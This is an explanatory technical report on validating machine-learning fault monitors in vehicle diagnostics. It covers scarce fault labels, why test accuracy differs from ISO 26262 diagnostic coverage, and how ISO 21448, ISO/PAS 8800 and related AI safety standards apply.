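# Safety assurance of machine-learning components in vehicle diagnostics: validation, scarce fault labels and the applicable standards

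## What vehicle diagnostics do and where machine learning enters

Vehicle diagnostics means detecting faults in a vehicle and looking for their causes. In a modern car, software does much of this while the engine runs. It consists of diagnostic monitors, functions that each check one component or system for a fault and report the result. There are many of these monitors. GM's *23OBDG06B ECM Summary Tables*, which set out monitors for the 2023 model year, run to 766 pages.

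The best-known part of vehicle diagnostics is on-board diagnostics (OBD), which the law requires to monitor emission-related parts, store fault codes and turn on the "check engine" lamp, formally the malfunction indicator lamp (MIL). California introduced the first OBD requirements for light-duty vehicles in 1991, according to DieselNet's guide *USA: On-Board Diagnostics*. Other diagnostic functions monitor the brakes, steering and batteries, or help a workshop plan repairs.

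Engineers have traditionally designed each monitor by hand, choosing a signal, a limit and the conditions under which the check runs. In some monitors, called learned monitors, they now use machine learning to fit all or part of the decision rule to recorded data. Learned monitors are harder to prove safe because the established rules for accepting safety-related software, especially the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, were developed for algorithms that engineers designed and faults they could specify and test.

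### One fault, from sensor to repair

The air-mass-flow sensor sits in the intake duct and measures the air entering the engine. The engine computer needs the figure to deliver the right amount of fuel at every speed and load, as the workshop text *DTC P0101* from Saab WIS Online explains. Now let the sensor drift, so that it reads low. Jung, Frisk and Krysander (2024), in *The LiU-ICE Benchmark*, a public dataset from a four-cylinder engine on a test bench, write such a fault as

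y = (1 + f)x,

where x is the true flow, y is the value the sensor reports and f is the size of the fault. With f = −0.15, a true flow of 40 grams per second reaches the computer as 34. The computer meters fuel for 34, and the mixture comes out too lean until other feedback makes up the difference.

Nothing in the car measures the drift directly, so a monitor can only compare the sensor's reading with another estimate of the same quantity. Saab's monitor uses two models of the airflow, one based partly on engine speed and throttle angle. If the model gives 41 grams per second and the sensor reads 34, the gap is 7. If the engineers have set the limit at 5, the monitor reports a fault once the gap has lasted long enough.

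Deciding that something is wrong is called fault detection. Early in the drift, at f = −0.05, the sensor reads 38 and the gap is only 3, so the monitor reports no fault. This is a missed detection. If the sensor is healthy but the driver stamps on the pedal, and the model lags by 6 grams per second, the monitor reports a fault that does not exist. This is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases in which a monitor reports a fault, and the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases in which it does. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so improving both rates requires a better model or a better signal.

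In the American scheme, as DieselNet describes it, the first detection of a fault does not switch on the lamp. The system stores a "pending" fault code and a snapshot of engine data. If the monitor finds the fault again in the next driving cycle in which it runs, the system stores a confirmed code and switches on the lamp. Otherwise it erases the pending code. Requiring two detections suppresses many false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently on one trip in a hundred, two in a row would occur in about one in ten thousand pairs of trips. But a second detection doesn't filter out errors that recur under the same conditions, such as those of a model that gives false alarms at high altitude in a car driven only in the mountains.

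The driver now takes the car to a workshop, where a technician reads code P0101, "Mass Air Flow Sensor Performance". Replacing the sensor is the obvious repair, but it may not fix the fault. In *Mass Air Flow Sensor Performance*, a GM TechLink notice about certain 2019–2020 trucks and SUVs, GM warned technicians that vehicles might come in with the sensor already replaced for P0101 when the fault was in an ignition relay or a fuse-block terminal. In a second notice with the same title, GM traced the code to a badly crimped wire and told technicians not to replace the sensor. On some 2020 Corvettes, a loose carbon patch was restricting airflow past the sensor, according to GM TechLink's *Loose Carbon Patch in Air Cleaner Housing*.

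In these cases the monitor had detected a real problem, but fault isolation, the step of deciding which component is at fault, failed. A fault code indicates the likely area of a fault, and a technician who takes it to identify a broken part will sometimes replace a part that was not faulty.

### What an error costs

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on what the monitor is for, and vehicle diagnostics serves three quite different purposes.

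Diagnostics also serve a legal purpose, which is emission control. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic System Requirements* for heavy-duty engines require systems that detect malfunctions of the emission systems for the actual life of the engine, notify the driver and store codes. If the system misses a malfunction, the vehicle pollutes more than it should, perhaps for years. False alarms lead to needless workshop visits, and manufacturers feel their effects more directly. Thomas (2004), in *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood*, interviewed Craig Stephens, a powertrain research manager at Ford, about a misfire monitor. Stephens called false alarms the most serious errors because they send customers to seek service for problems that do not exist.

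That ranking would be hard to defend for a monitor that acts as a safety mechanism, meaning a function that detects or controls faults so that the vehicle stays in or reaches a safe state. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Vehicle Fault Diagnosis to Revolutionize Automotive Maintenance* (Hossain, Rahman and Ramasamy, 2024) reviews several candidates. One is a plausibility check for motion sensors, which estimates the whole vehicle's motion from the wheel speeds, uses that estimate to calculate the speed each wheel should have, and compares the result with the measured speed. Another checks for faulty current and voltage sensors in a lithium-ion battery pack by comparing the battery's state of charge with an independent estimate. People can get hurt if these checks miss a fault, because stability control may brake the wrong wheel in the first case and the battery may charge beyond its safe limit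 in the second. False alarms can also be dangerous, since the usual safe reaction is to switch a function off or cut power, and a sudden loss of power in fast traffic is a hazard.

In workshop and fleet maintenance, the stakes are time and money. *ML Based Misfire Prognostics using Connected Vehicle Data*, for instance, describes an algorithm that predicts which vehicles will later store a misfire code, so that the manufacturer can correct the problem with a software update and save on warranty repairs. A wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary update or leaves a repair to be done later.

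These purposes depend on how a monitor is used, not on which part it checks. The drifting flow sensor raises emissions and can lead to a wasted repair. It can also affect how the car drives. In a service bulletin for the 2020–2022 Buick Encore GX, GM listed P0101 among the codes that technicians might find alongside a "Reduced Engine Power" message, while its engineers were still looking for the cause. Evidence that satisfies a fleet manager may therefore fall well short of what is needed once the same algorithm can limit engine power.

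### Ways to build a monitor

The simplest monitors compare a signal with a fixed threshold. GM's 2023 tables contain one for camshaft position that takes a sample every 100 milliseconds and fails the system if 100 out of 300 samples are bad, so a full window lasts 30 seconds. Engineers chose these numbers, and a reviewer can question each one.

A fixed limit works poorly where the healthy value itself changes all the time, as airflow does. The remedy is a physical model: equations that predict what a healthy system would do under the present conditions. The difference between the measured signal and the prediction is the residual (the −7 grams per second above). Several residuals together can also isolate a fault, provided that each is sensitive to some faults and blind to others. Take three checks on the engine's air path. The first compares the flow sensor with an estimate from the throttle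 opening and the pressure ahead of the throttle, which the intercooler pressure sensor measures. The second compares the flow sensor with an estimate from engine speed and the pressure in the intake manifold, behind the throttle. The third compares the two estimates with each other. At small throttle openings, where the pressure behind the throttle hardly affects the flow through it, the pattern is roughly this:

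| Fault | Flow sensor against throttle estimate | Flow sensor against manifold estimate | Throttle estimate against manifold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor drifts | alarm | alarm | quiet |
| Intercooler pressure sensor drifts | alarm | quiet | alarm |
| Manifold pressure sensor drifts | quiet | alarm | alarm |
| Intake manifold leaks | quiet | alarm | alarm |

Engineers call such a table a fault signature matrix. The last two rows are identical, so these checks can detect a leak but cannot distinguish it from a bad manifold pressure sensor. Separating the two requires more residuals. Jung and colleagues analysed the structure of a 94-equation model of their engine and found that all four of these faults can be detected and isolated from one another. Their analysis concerns which variables appear in which equations, so it does not establish that a small leak will stand out from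 sensor noise. They also point out that an accurate model takes expert knowledge and a lot of time to develop.

Machine learning can diagnose faults without the equations. A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled "healthy" or with the name of a fault. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's coefficients until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. With enough good examples, the classifier can both detect and isolate faults, but it can only choose among the labels in those examples.

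An anomaly detector learns what healthy operation looks like and reports departures from it, so it needs no examples of faults. One common type, the autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct a set of healthy signals, and a poor reconstruction counts as a warning. *Data-Driven Diagnosis of Electrified Vehicles*, a literature review by Muñoz Gutiérrez, Mukhtar and Wotawa (2024), describes one study that fed data from 58 powertrain sensors into detectors of this type. Anomaly detectors may flag unusual but healthy operation, such as towing a trailer up a steep hill, and may miss a fault that develops slowly. An anomaly score alone also does not identify which component is faulty.

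Many designs mix these approaches. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) keeps the logic of the signature matrix but replaces the physical equations with regression models fitted to healthy data, so the pattern of alarms still points to a component. *A bibliometric literature review of integrated data and model* (2025) found that in the most widely used arrangement, a physical model produces the residuals and a learned algorithm interprets them. It also lists poor interpretability among the weaknesses of current hybrids. It matters for assurance which part of a monitor is learned, because a reviewer has a number to check when a learned airflow prediction is paired with a fixed limit, but much less to check when a classifier goes straight from raw signals to a verdict.

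### Labels and why they are scarce

A label is the recorded truth about a case, such as whether a stretch of data came from a healthy car or one with a leaking manifold. Training data are the examples used to fit a learned monitor, and test data are examples held back to measure how well it does on cases it was not fitted to. The choice of test data makes a large difference. Stephens's team at Ford held back about 30 percent of its misfire data for a first test, then ran a final test on fresh data from a different vehicle. The second test is much harder. Data held back from the same drives share the car, its sensors and often the weather with the training data, so a network can score well on them by learning the characteristics of one car.

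A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in use. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work with gearboxes and motors, write that changing operating conditions cause significant losses in diagnostic performance. Cars meet many such changes, including cold, altitude, fuel quality, worn parts and new software versions. An unknown fault, by contrast, is a fault of a type absent from the training data. The Corvette's carbon patch would be an unknown fault for any classifier trained only on sensor drift and leaks. Such a classifier has no correct answer available, so it will pick a wrong one, possibly with high confidence, unless its designers gave it a way to abstain.

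More labelled faults would help with all of this, but they are hard to get. Faults are rare, and *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) observes that maintenance makes them rarer in industrial machines, because operators service equipment before it fails. Engineers can induce faults, but Jung and colleagues call such experiments expensive, time-consuming and sometimes impossible, and some faults, such as a battery fire on the road, are too dangerous to induce. Induced faults also differ from naturally occurring ones. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026), a study of oil wells, notes that most public benchmarks have clean labels only because experimenters staged the faults, and that results from controlled experiments often fail to carry over to real deployment.

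Workshops write millions of repair records that could supply fault labels, but the GM notices show how those labels can be wrong. A technician who reads P0101 might fit a new flow sensor and write down "flow sensor replaced" when the true cause was a loose crimp. A classifier trained on that record will learn to repeat the technician's mistake. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier survey, which found that real-world vehicle data is often only partly labelled and is laborious to annotate.

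Fault examples can be scarce even in large datasets. The benchmark by Jung and colleagues contains 23 fault realisations, each a single physical occurrence of a fault with its own size, vehicle and conditions. They recorded 20 samples a second over driving cycles of about 30 minutes, with each fault starting after roughly two minutes, so one recording yields more than 33,000 faulty samples from a single realisation.

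### Research and production

Research on learned diagnosis has grown quickly. Muñoz Gutiérrez and colleagues searched eight databases for work on electric-vehicle motor systems, screened 754 distinct records and kept 109 papers, of which five dated from 2018 and 37 from 2023. Hossain and colleagues report accuracies as high as 99.39 percent, achieved in classifying suspension faults from vibration data, but they also list the lack of real fault examples as an unsolved problem. These paper counts and accuracies indicate interest and promise, but they do not show how many cars on the road use a learned monitor.

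Machine learning was used for diagnostics in production vehicles before the boom in papers on the subject. Thomas reported in 2004 that the 2005 Aston Martin DB9 had the first neural network in an engine control module. It detected misfires, or failed combustion events, from small disturbances in the crankshaft's rotation. A V-12's cylinders fire in such quick succession that, according to Stephens, conventional computing could not meet the legal requirements. Ford's *2007 MY OBD System Operation Summary for Gasoline Engines* (2007) describes a related monitor, piloted on the 2006 Econoline van and used on the 6.8-litre V-10. Its network was tiny by present standards, with 23 nodes and 469 coefficients. It took in crankshaft acceleration, engine speed, load and camshaft position, and output 1 for a misfire and 0 otherwise.

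Conventional code around the network counted misfires over 1,000 revolutions and compared the rate with a limit of 1 to 2 percent. A ten-cylinder engine fires 5,000 times in 1,000 revolutions, so at the lower limit 50 detected misfires would register a malfunction. A network that wrongly flagged one healthy firing in a thousand would add about five, and the lamp would stay off. If it wrongly flagged one in fifty, it would add a hundred, and the lamp could come on in a healthy van. The same monitor therefore has very different false alarm rates per firing and per trip, and a rate quoted without its unit is nearly useless.

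The neural network soon disappeared from Ford's documents. Ford's summary for the 2009 model year listed only two misfire technologies, both hand-designed signal-processing methods (Ford, 2008). The list does not show whether the network had performed poorly or cheaper methods had come to match it.

Misfire was also an unusually easy problem to start with. An engineer can cause one at will by withholding spark or fuel for a single firing, knows exactly when it happened, and can repeat it a moment later on the same engine. Stephens's team produced labels in bulk by forcing its test vehicle into every type of misfire it could think of. Engineers can't produce labels in bulk this way for a cracked manifold, a corroded connector or a flow sensor that drifts over three years.

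## What functional-safety and AI standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and its current edition dates from 2018. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Anyone who wants to use a diagnostic monitor as a safety mechanism under the standard has to prove that the monitor catches enough of the dangerous failures in the part it checks and that the monitor itself was developed with enough care, both of which are harder to prove for a learned monitor.

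### From a hazard to a tested monitor

To assess a monitor that looks for faulty current and voltage sensors in a battery pack, engineers list what could go wrong in the vehicle before they consider the monitor. In this case, a false reading could let the charger overcharge the cells until they catch fire. Engineers then grade each hazardous event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists these as severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain); exposure, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability); and controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

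The three grades together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strictly the team must work, from A to D. Events below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements for them. When each class number is at least 1, using the official table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

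If a team grades overcharging as S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C2 for controllability, the grades add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) also lists ASIL C for preventing overcharge in its sample safety goals, with ASIL B for over-discharge and ASIL D for fire. The grades are judgements. A team that thinks the driver can do nothing about an overcharging pack will choose C3, which raises the level to ASIL D and makes every later requirement stricter.

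The team then writes a safety goal, "the battery shall not overcharge", and breaks it down into requirements that inherit the goal's ASIL. One requirement might be to detect a dangerous current-sensor error and disconnect the pack within 60 seconds. The deadline comes from the fault tolerant time interval, roughly the time between a fault and the harm it can cause. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), a mechanism that controls a fault but misses this deadline cannot count in the hardware metrics. Much OBD practice is too slow to qualify, because a monitor that acts only after a second driving cycle cannot protect against a hazard that develops in a minute. The rule is less strict for latent faults, which do no harm until another fault occurs. For ASIL C and D, one check between switching the vehicle on and off can be enough.

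Software development follows a V-shaped sequence. Engineers specify the requirements, the architecture and the individual units of code, then work back up from the units, testing each level against its specification. Tables in the standard grade methods as recommended or highly recommended for each ASIL. The error-handling table, reproduced in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C, meaning that the software prioritizes some functions to limit the harm from a failure. At ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. Teams may use methods that are not in the tables, or depart from a requirement, if they give a rationale that stands up to evaluation. Teams can therefore use learned monitors, but the case for them depends heavily on that rationale.

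Learned coefficients fit awkwardly into this process. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines calibration data as values that engineers apply as software parameters after the build, such as an idle speed. The 469 coefficients in Ford's old misfire network could be classed as calibration data. But they largely make up the network's function, rather than adjusting one that somebody specified, as an idle speed does, and no reviewer can judge them one at a time.

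Another option is ASIL decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent elements share a redundant safety requirement and each can then have a lower ASIL. For overcharge protection, a simple voltage cut-off might be assigned the higher of the two ASILs and a learned monitor the lower, although it is disputed whether a learned component can be given an ASIL of its own. The difficulty is making the two independent, because one fault can defeat both if they rely on the same voltage sensor. Decomposition does not change the requirements for random hardware failures.

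Verification includes fault injection, in which engineers insert artificial faults and observe the result. *Functional safety verification for ISO 26262*, a conference presentation, lists it as recommended for ASIL A and B and highly recommended for C and D. A monitor needs two such tests, one that distorts the current signal to see whether the monitor notices and one that damages the monitor itself. For neural networks, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest breaking links or randomly changing weights. The second test matters because a monitor that can take action can cause harm on its own. For hardware, *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms* similarly distinguishes faults in the active part of a mechanism, which may violate a safety goal directly, from faults in the passive part, which do so only in combination with another fault. For example,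 a battery monitor can cause harm directly by wrongly cutting power, but if it just stops working, it causes none until a sensor also fails.

### Diagnostic coverage and the fault metrics

ISO 26262 uses diagnostic coverage to show that a monitor catches enough failures. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

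Suppose the battery's current sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 100 FIT and the monitor has 90 percent coverage. The monitor detects 90 FIT of those failures and misses the other 10. A fleet of a million cars, each running 400 hours a year, would have 40 dangerous sensor failures a year, four of them undetected.

The single-point fault metric extends this calculation to all the safety-related hardware behind a safety goal:

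single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of dangerous failures that no mechanism catches ÷ total failure rate)

For the sensor alone, it is 1 − 10/100, or 90 percent. A second figure, the latent-fault metric, does a similar job for faults that lie unnoticed until another occurs. There is also a ceiling on the overall rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal. *Making autonomous cars safe*, a presentation on chip design, gives these targets:

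| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Rate of safety-goal violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% | 100 FIT |
| C | 97% | 80% | 100 FIT |
| D | 99% | 90% | 10 FIT |

The ceilings in the last column match those in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). ISO 26262 requires teams to consider its target values at ASIL C and D and recommends doing so at ASIL B.

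The battery monitor's 90 percent coverage would therefore be enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C, which allows the sensor only 3 undetected FIT if it has to meet the target alone. However, the metric is calculated across all components together. If the design also includes a controller with a failure rate of 400 FIT and 99 percent coverage, the controller adds 4 undetected FIT. The total is then 14 undetected FIT out of 500, so the metric rises to 97.2 percent and the design meets the ASIL C target without any improvement to the monitor. The separate ceiling on undetected failures rules out only some of these designs, since 14 FIT is over the limit for ASIL D but well within the limit for ASIL C.

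Before they have measurements, engineers commonly assume one of three coverage levels: 60 percent (low), 90 percent (medium) or 99 percent (high). *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses these figures for mechanisms rated QM, ASIL B and ASIL D respectively, and warns that its failure rates do not necessarily reflect reality. Assuming a level is reasonable for familiar techniques, such as comparing two redundant sensors, because engineers know which failures those techniques miss. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained network, so its developers would have to demonstrate its coverage.

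### Why test accuracy is not coverage

The monitor's score on a test set does not show this, because it measures something else, as an invented example illustrates. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) takes four typical kinds of sensor failure from Part 5 of ISO 26262: the signal goes out of range, acquires an offset, sticks at a plausible value or oscillates. Suppose the current sensor's 100 FIT are divided among the four as follows, and a learned monitor detects each kind at the rate shown, counted per fault realisation.

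| Failure | Failure rate (FIT) | Detection rate | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Offset | 55 | 40% | 33 |
| Stuck at a plausible value | 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Oscillation | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Total | 100 | | 35.5 |

Now suppose 95 percent of the test cases are healthy and the engineers induced each of the four failures equally often in the rest. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor classifies about 98 percent of the cases correctly. Its average detection rate is 80 percent, but its diagnostic coverage is 64.5 percent, barely above the low band.

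Accuracy is high mainly because most cases are healthy. The detection rate excludes healthy cases but gives all four failures equal weight, while coverage weights each failure by how often it happens in the field. To reach 97 percent coverage with the other rows unchanged, the monitor would have to detect 99.1 percent of offsets. Demonstrating a rate that high requires far more faulty sensors than most test sets contain.

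Diagnostic coverage also depends on the size of a fault and when it is detected. An offset too small to overcharge the battery is not a dangerous failure, so missing it does not reduce coverage. Detections after the deadline do not count towards coverage, but a benchmark that scores each sample separately may still count thousands of correct results for a fault the monitor detected ten minutes too late.

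Coverage is also meaningful only for hardware with a failure rate. A leaking manifold or a loose carbon patch is not a failure of an electronic element, so a monitor that finds one may be valuable without adding anything to the metrics. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor for an AI component and argues that it provides the diagnostic coverage ISO 26262 demands when the component fails silently. But an AI component that makes a mistake on unfamiliar input has not suffered a random hardware failure, and no one knows how many unfamiliar inputs to expect per billion hours. The monitor may be a good idea, but its success rate on test cases does not belong in the single-point fault metric.

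### Malfunction or insufficiency?

ISO 26262 explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses this for some systems. It covers harm from foreseeable misuse and from functional insufficiencies, which Skoglund and colleagues describe as limits in technical performance or gaps in the specification that lead to hazardous behaviour under particular conditions. A typical example is a camera that cannot detect an obstacle in low sun.

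Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue against complacency about parts rated QM. Their example is a hands-off driving feature whose perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable, so the driver lets go of the wheel. They rated the unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Yet their ISO 21448 analysis gave the same event severity S2 and controllability C2, which is enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. The team assumed that this risk was too high, so the example shows that a QM part can be dangerous but not how often one is. In diagnostics too, a QM rating holds only for the assessed use.

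When a battery's current sensor drifts and the learned monitor fails to detect it, the type of problem depends on the cause. If a memory fault has corrupted one of the monitor's coefficients, the monitor has had a random hardware failure. If a programmer supplied the current in amps when the network requires milliamps, the software has a systematic fault. ISO 26262 covers both. But the software may be running exactly as its developers built it and miss the drift because the training data contained no drifting sensors at −20 °C. In that case nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the miss is an insufficiency. Wrong labels in the training data are harder to classify, because somebody made a mistake during development but the finished network does what it was trained to do.

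ISO 26262 accounts for faults that a monitor misses even when it is working correctly. A hand-set threshold also misses small drifts, and the hardware metrics count the dangerous ones as failures without coverage. This works because an engineer can calculate which drifts fall below the threshold. With a learned monitor, the exact detection boundary is unknown and may move with temperature, ageing or retraining, so the figure for failures without coverage is uncertain.

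ISO 21448 will not usually help with diagnostic monitors, because it applies only where safety depends on situational awareness, chiefly in driver assistance and automated driving. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) states that ISO 21448 does not apply to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 does. The same presumably holds for most diagnostic monitors, since they observe the vehicle and not the road. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448's idea of an insufficiency to such systems. According to ISO's summary, it addresses "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements together. The developers of a learned monitor therefore have to deal with a missed dangerous fault whatever the cause of the miss, although the remedy will differ. A software bug needs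 a correction, while a gap in the training data may call for more data or a narrower range of use.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published the document in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it concentrates on machine learning. It defines an AI system as an "item or element that utilises one or ...", as quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). The definition sets no minimum size, so even Ford's 23-node misfire network would qualify. The specification covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, and a learned monitor can be either.

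The specification does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a manufacturer's server that predicts misfires from fleet data. It can still serve as a reference for such a server if no other guidance exists, and it does cover the server's effects on AI inside the vehicle.

ISO 26262 still applies to most of the vehicle function. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 governs the AI system as a whole and the AI models inside it, while ISO 26262 governs the complete vehicle function, the conventional elements and any part of the AI system that is not itself an AI model. For example, a monitor might compare a learned airflow prediction with the sensor reading and apply a fixed limit to the difference. The learned prediction falls under ISO/PAS 8800, and the code that filters the signals, calculates the difference and checks it against the limit falls under ISO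 26262. If a classifier instead goes straight from raw signals to a diagnosis, much less of the monitor falls under ISO 26262, which is the older and better-established standard.

#### The AI safety life cycle

The life cycle begins with safety requirements from the surrounding system, since the hazard analysis is done under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The developers refine these into requirements for the AI system, choose a type of model and protective measures, prepare the data, train and test the model, analyse its errors, and plan how to monitor it in use. Throughout, they build an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI system is acceptably safe.

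The process is more iterative than the conventional one. Skoglund and colleagues list three reasons why an AI system may fall short of its requirements: the team cannot find suitable training and test data, the model does not generalise to new conditions, or there is too little evidence that the system complies. The engineers may then have to change the surrounding system, for instance by adding redundancy or restricting the conditions in which the AI system operates. Such restrictions are familiar in diagnostics, where monitors often run only at certain speeds or temperatures. But they reduce coverage, because a monitor that is switched off in the cold cannot detect faults then.

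Skoglund and colleagues suggest supplementing traditional testing with methods aimed at AI. These include statistical tests with confidence intervals, disturbances added to the inputs, searches that use the model itself to find difficult cases, and cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the data into different training and test sets. None of these methods makes up for a shortage of faults. Cross-validation, for example, makes better use of 23 fault realisations but does not add new ones.

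#### Data and safety properties

ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets their own life cycle, which covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. It does so because the examples used in supervised learning replace much of the specification that a programmer would work from in conventional development.

For the flow-sensor monitor, a safety analysis of the dataset might show that many of the "faulty sensor" labels come from repair invoices and that some of those sensors were fine. The requirements might then call for a bench test of every replaced sensor, and for data that include drifts of several sizes, at several temperatures, from more than one vehicle. Verification would check whether the data meet those requirements, and validation would check whether data of this kind represent the cars on the road. Maintenance would mean updating the dataset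 when a supplier changes the sensor. These steps are sensible and would expose many weaknesses that a single accuracy figure does not show, but they assume that examples of the faults can be collected.

The specification also describes safety-related properties that an assurance argument can use. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), it addresses problems including robustness, generalisation and explainability, and recommends remedies including redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. In a battery monitor, robustness would mean that a little electrical noise does not change the diagnosis. Generalisation would mean that the monitor works on packs that supplied no training data, and explainability would mean that an engineer can find out why it raised an alarm. Of the standards it compares, the same study rates ISO/PAS 8800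 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but it concludes that these standards still do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks.

#### Monitoring in operation

Assurance continues after the sale. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on collecting field data, evaluating the risks found in it, taking countermeasures and periodically re-examining the assurance argument. If developers retrain a model, they need to consider validation and approval again before deploying it. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft also covers distribution shift and data unlike those used in training.

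Field data on a learned monitor reveal false alarms more readily than missed detections. False alarms bring customers to the workshop, where someone may notice that the part is healthy. Missed detections go unnoticed unless the fault gets worse or another check finds it. A manufacturer that collects only the monitor's own alarms could therefore conclude that the monitor is improving when it is missing more faults.

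#### What it leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as a language model that assigns fault labels from repair records or writes the code for a monitor. It does have a chapter on trusting the frameworks and tools that engineers use to develop AI models, which covers a conventional program for training a network. The lack of specific guidance matters for diagnostics because automatic labelling could help with the shortage of fault labels, but its errors would pass into the training data.

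The specification doesn't set a general pass mark either. According to ISO's introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its risk is acceptable. Two competent assessors could look at the same monitor and the same 23 faults and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

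### What has changed since 2017

Salay and colleagues examined the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, and found five areas where machine learning caused problems. The software part of the standard listed 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. In the paper's best-known result, about 40 percent of these 34 did not apply to learned components. The rule against using a variable name more than once, for instance, has no meaning for a trained network. Other techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program together. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing boundary values, still worked. The highly recommended techniques that worked unchanged were mostly for the lower ASILs, although the higher ASILs require more rigorous assurance.

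ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex that analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, the analysis covers the system and software parts of ISO 26262. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance rather than binding requirements.

A second gap was that a training set cannot replace a complete specification, because it always leaves cases out. The rules on deriving requirements and managing datasets provide a process for closing much of this gap, but they do not specify how many examples are enough. Salay and colleagues also called for fault-finding methods designed for machine learning, and ISO/PAS 8800 now has a model of how AI errors arise and a chapter on safety analysis. They wanted the definition of hazard to include harm from the way people interact with automation when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 partly covers this through foreseeable misuse,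 although it does not apply to most diagnostic monitors.

On the fifth point, Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end learning, in which one model replaces a chain of separate components, because assessors rely on being able to examine each component. ISO took a different approach in ISO/PAS 8800, which is not restricted to particular AI methods and has annexes on identifying software units within neural networks and on protective architectures.

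They proposed that the standard could require conventional programming for functions that engineers can fully specify, and that machine learning should be for functions that are hard to specify, such as recognising pedestrians. This recommendation would still cause arguments in vehicle diagnostics. One short equation can describe a drifting flow sensor, so an assessor might ask why anyone needs machine learning to detect it. The developer would reply that detecting the fault also requires knowing what healthy airflow looks like, which is hard to specify for every engine, climate and driving style.

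### Revisions under way

ISO/PAS 8800 also draws on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that applies to all industries. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design safety functions. The last is close to the subject that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. TR 5469 also classifies AI by the task it performs and by how far existing standards can demonstrate its safety. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. A small regression model with a few physically meaningful coefficients might plausibly belong there, in which case its developers could rely on ISO 26262 alone. A deep network trained on raw signals would be much harder to place there.

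A technical report can provide information but cannot set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is planned as a technical specification in three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will cover requirements, *Part 2* will cover guidance and *Part 3* will cover examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026.

ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. In June 2026 it began a technical report on applying the specification to automotive use cases. On October 7 it registered the first two parts of a full International Standard, the ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* covers general requirements.

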